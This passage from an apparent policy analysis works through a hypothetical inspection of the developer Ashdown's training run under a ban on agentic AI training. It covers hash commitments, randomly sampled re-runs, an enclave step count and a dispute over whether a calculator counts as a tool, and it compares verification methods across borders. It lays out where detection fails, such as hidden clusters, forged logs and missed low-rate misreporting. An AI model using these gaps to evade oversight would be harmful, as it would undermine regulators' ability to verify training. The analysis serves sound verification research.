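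The invoice log seems inconsistent with that, because the model calls a calculator in 1,200 episodes. For example, one invoice lists 14 hours at $37.50 an hour and a total of $543. The model writes 14 × 37.50, a program inserts 525, and the model then answers that the invoice charges $18 too much. Ashdown regards this as one response with some arithmetic in the middle, but an inspector could call it a two-step episode with a tool.

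| Step | What the inspectors learn | What Ashdown reveals | Time and cost (invented) | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and legal terms | Which records exist | Its list of stages and record types | 6 weeks before training; $250,000 | Ashdown resists defining a term |
| Commitments | That each record existed by a certain hour | Hashes | 125 days; $760,000 | A late or missing hash |
| Selecting inspectors | Nothing about the recipe | Its dealings with the candidates | 3 weeks as training ends; $800,000 | Ashdown rejects the reinforcement learning experts |
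| Random re-runs | Whether the records reproduce the weights, and how much computing the jobs need | Code, settings, data and graders, but only inside the facility | 2 weeks; $391,000 | A mismatch or a missing program |
| Enclave check | The number of steps and tool calls in every episode | The format of its logs | 2 weeks; $60,000 | Token totals that disagree |
| Supervised reading | What the disputed program does | The calculator, the grader's structure and 150 episodes | 1 week; $30,000 | A file that doesn't match its fingerprint |
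| Report | Ashdown's answer to the findings | What the verdict has to mention | 3 weeks; $40,000 | A late request to soften a finding |

The inspection costs about $2.3 million, a tenth as much as the training run. It also keeps the model off the market for eight weeks after training ends, which may hurt Ashdown more than the bill.

### Before training ends

The two sides adopt the four claims and the legal terms without much trouble, but the scope document counts any tool call as an outside action without defining "tool". Nobody mentions the calculator, because Ashdown's engineers think of it as part of the grader. The regulator could have found the calculator in the first week by asking for a list of every program whose output can enter the model's text during an episode.

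During training, Ashdown sends the regulator 3,000 hourly Merkle roots. It also keeps 10,000 one-terabyte checkpoints, which costs $600,000 for six months. The remaining $160,000 pays for deterministic calculation in the two reinforcement learning stages. A near match is good enough for pretraining, but in reinforcement learning one rounding difference can change a word in the model's response and then everything after it.

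Baker and colleagues suggest making a developer's results depend on a value that the inspector supplies, which would show that the developer produced them after receiving the value. Ashdown's regulator does this by sending a new random number every hour. Ashdown uses the number to choose the words in the model's responses, so it can't have written the responses months earlier.

The regulator then picks an auditor, two engineers and two of its own officials. Ashdown rejects one candidate who used to work for a competitor. Most of the $800,000 is for the year after the verdict, when the two engineers may not work for AI developers and the regulator pays them $300,000 each.

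### Re-running a random sample

Nobody should be able to predict which segments the facility will re-run. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training, selects the sample by hashing the developer's commitments together with a public random value that appears only after the developer has posted those commitments. Ashdown's regulator uses the same method, so neither side has to trust the other's random numbers.

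The run has 10,000 segments of 960 chip-hours each. The inspectors draw 30 segments from each of the two reinforcement learning stages, 100 from pretraining and fine-tuning combined, and the three where weights pass from one stage to the next. If 10 per cent of the segments in either reinforcement learning stage were false, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 3 per cent of the pretraining and fine-tuning segments were false, the chance would be 95 per cent.

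The 163 re-runs take a 500-chip facility 13 days. Looking for rarer cheating would cost far more. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which catching misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records takes 3,200 checks. That many checks would cost Ashdown's regulator $7.7 million, nearly a third of the cost of the training run.

Nine of the 30 re-runs from the invoice stage stop because the facility lacks a calculator program that the grader calls. Ashdown supplies it, and all nine then match their records. The inspectors have learned about the calculator from the failed re-runs, before anyone has read any of the log.

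The re-runs also help test claim 1. The declared jobs account for 11.7 million of the 12 million chip-hours, and power meters show that the chips were idle for another 260,000. That leaves 40,000 unexplained. The re-runs needed 1 per cent less computing than Ashdown declared for the same segments. If Ashdown overstated every job by that much, another 117,000 chip-hours would be unexplained.

A hidden job could therefore have used up to 157,000 chip-hours, which is enough to repeat the invoice stage twice. The agreed limit is 200,000, so claim 1 passes. The regulator couldn't have set the limit much lower without failing developers because of measurement errors, so it relies on interviews with Ashdown's staff to make up for the high limit.

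### Counting steps in the enclave

The checking program runs for three hours on one protected server in a neutral data centre, but preparing it takes two weeks. Trask and colleagues had a similar experience when they tested Google's Gemini model in an enclave. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, while the enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computing required.

That test also required the evaluators to place some trust in Google. Google's engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so the evaluators had to accept parts they couldn't inspect. A Google service also checked the enclave's attestation. Ashdown's regulator can refuse both compromises. Its program only reads logs, so it needs no proprietary model code, and each side can check the chip's signature itself.

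The program finds that 48,800 episodes each contain one response and no outside action. The other 1,200 contain 1,290 calculator calls, because 90 of them contain two. The logs also contain 10,320 more tokens than the cluster's counters show the model generated. The difference is eight tokens per call, which fits the length of the calculator's replies. The program returns "unclear" for claims 2 and 3 and writes the episode numbers of those 1,200 to an encrypted file.

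### Reading the calculator

The two engineers open that file in Ashdown's reading room. They may read only flagged episodes, so they choose the 90 with two calls and a random 60 of the rest. They also read the 84-line calculator and the invoice grader, with the grader's penalties replaced by labels. Both programs match the fingerprints that the scheduler recorded when the job started.

The calculator accepts only digits and arithmetic signs. It can't open a file or reach another machine, but it has a memory key. In the 90 episodes with two calls, the model used the result of its first calculation in its second. The program cleared the memory when each episode ended. The engineers find no other call in the grader.

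When the inspectors leave, the neutral reviewer tries all their logins to confirm that none still works. Hurel and colleagues list lingering access among the main security risks. They cite a report that a contractor had left open to anyone a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

### Two definitions of "agentic"

The facts are now settled, and the verdict depends on what counts as a tool.

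Researchers' usage mostly supports counting the calculator. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes an episode as a series of turns. In each turn, the model either calls a tool and receives an observation, or finishes with an answer. The invoice episode has one call with its observation and one finish, so its horizon is T = 2. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats each interaction as a separate step. *SENTINEL*'s account of agentic reinforcement learning includes two projects that trained models to use computational tools while reasoning.

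The formal comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less decisive. The invoice episode has more than one step and a tool call, as agentic training does. But the calculator's reply is fully predictable, and they define agentic training as taking place in dynamic, uncertain environments.

Under a broad definition, every tool call counts, whatever the tool does and whoever answers it, so multi-step tool-use episodes made up 2.4 per cent of Ashdown's rewarded training. Claims 2 and 3 are therefore false, and Ashdown fails the inspection. The public summary gives the share of episodes that broke the rule as between 1 and 10 per cent and includes Ashdown's reply.

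Under a narrow definition, a tool call counts only if the reply can depend on something other than what the model has written in that episode. The calculator's replies depend only on what the model has written in that episode, even when it uses the memory key. No episode breaks the rule, so claims 2 and 3 are true. Every re-run matched and the deployed weights have the right fingerprint, which supports claim 4. Ashdown therefore passes. The summary should still mention the calculator, since some customers may want to know about it.

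The narrow definition seems closer to the rule's purpose, because arithmetic isn't the reason for banning agents. But it would allow a developer to train a model on 60-move games against a chess program that always plays the same move in a given position. Each reply would depend only on the model's own moves, yet winning would take long-term planning. The definition would also allow training in which the model invents the tools' replies, as in *EnvACE*.

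The narrow definition also requires Ashdown to reveal more, because an inspector has to read every program that replies to the model. Under the broad definition, the enclave's count is enough, and nobody has to read the grader.

For future inspections, the regulator should therefore adopt the broad definition, publish a short list of exempt tools such as calculators, and limit the number of calls per episode. It can't fairly choose a definition for this inspection after seeing the log. A practical solution is for Ashdown to repeat the invoice stage without the calculator, starting from the last checkpoint of the contract stage. That would cost $192,000 and take its cluster about 19 hours, and the stage would need a new check, but the total cost would still be lower than that of a lawsuit.

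### If the inspectors represent a rival state

Now suppose two rival governments have agreed to the same ban, and the inspectors work for the government on the other side from Ashdown's. Nothing else about Ashdown changes.

The four claims still work, although the governments would have to agree on what counts as a tool before signing. The hourly commitments also still work. So does the random draw, because neither government controls the public random value.

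The legal terms and the rules for inspectors lose most of their effect because no court can punish a leak, and keeping inspectors away from AI developers for a year doesn't deter someone whose job is to report to their home government.

That rules out the supervised reading of the grader. Ashdown could still hand over the calculator, since its 84 lines of arithmetic contain little worth protecting. But the inspectors couldn't read the grader to check for a second hidden call, so they could no longer apply the narrow definition with confidence.

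The inspection also has to drop the enclave, at least for a rival that distrusts American chips. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. Once someone builds the software, a zero-knowledge proof about the logs could replace the enclave's count, but the rival would still need re-runs.

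Those re-runs need a different facility, because in a neutral commercial data centre the rival's operators would work near Ashdown's data and graders. Scher and Thiergart note that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run because the developer hands over the whole training transcript. That handover would also make a leak very damaging. The governments would need either a site that each guards against the other or three separate clusters whose verdicts must agree, and neither exists yet.

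In 2026, a rival could therefore confirm that Ashdown's records haven't changed since it committed to them, but not that they describe the training that actually took place. That leaves claims 2, 3 and 4 unproven. A shared facility would make claim 4 checkable. It would also help with claims 2 and 3, although methods for detecting forged records are weaker for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

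Even then, the rival could not verify Claim 1. Meters and network taps could cover the declared cluster, but the rival would also have to rule out secret ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He cites an estimate that around half of the new methods behind two well-known models took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, and says he knows of no way to find all clusters of that size.

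Eight chips would need 400 days to repeat Ashdown's invoice stage, so a cluster that small is better for testing ideas than for training the product. But 200 chips could do it in 16 days and would still be easy to hide. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding such projects. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Signed statements from a developer's employees would be cheap, but he thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

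### The four methods compared

For a domestic inspection, the methods work best together. The enclave counts every episode, re-runs check a sample of the records, and people decide the cases that a program can't.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too expensive to replace the re-runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to Ashdown's two reinforcement learning stages, proving them would cost $480 million, or 20 times as much as the whole run.

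Enclaves are closer to use, but mainly for limited tasks. Trask and colleagues still list evaluation across many machines as future work.

| | Human inspection | Secure enclave | Re-running samples | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: the register lists every large job | Partly, through meters, interviews and site visits | No; it can only add up the declared jobs | Partly, by showing how much computing the jobs needed | No |
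| Claim 2: no multi-step tool-use episodes | On a sample, and in disputed cases | Yes, if the logs are true and complete | Tests whether the logs are true | Yes, if the logs are true and complete |
| Claim 3: every rewarded episode was one response with no outside action | On a sample, and in disputed cases | Yes, if the logs are true and complete | Tests whether the logs are true | Yes, if the logs are true and complete |
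| Claim 4: the deployed weights came from this run | Only by comparing fingerprints | Only if the training took place inside it | Yes, with a known chance of missing a false segment | In principle, but only very small models so far |
| Readiness in 2026 | Ready | Tested on finished models; a log checker still has to be built | Working code for fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters; no test on reinforcement learning at Ashdown's scale | Log proofs look affordable, but nobody has built one for this purpose |
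| Remaining leak | Whatever the inspectors remember | Side channels, broken chips and the answers themselves | Data, settings and graders, if the facility's guards or searches fail | The statement proved and the answers themselves |
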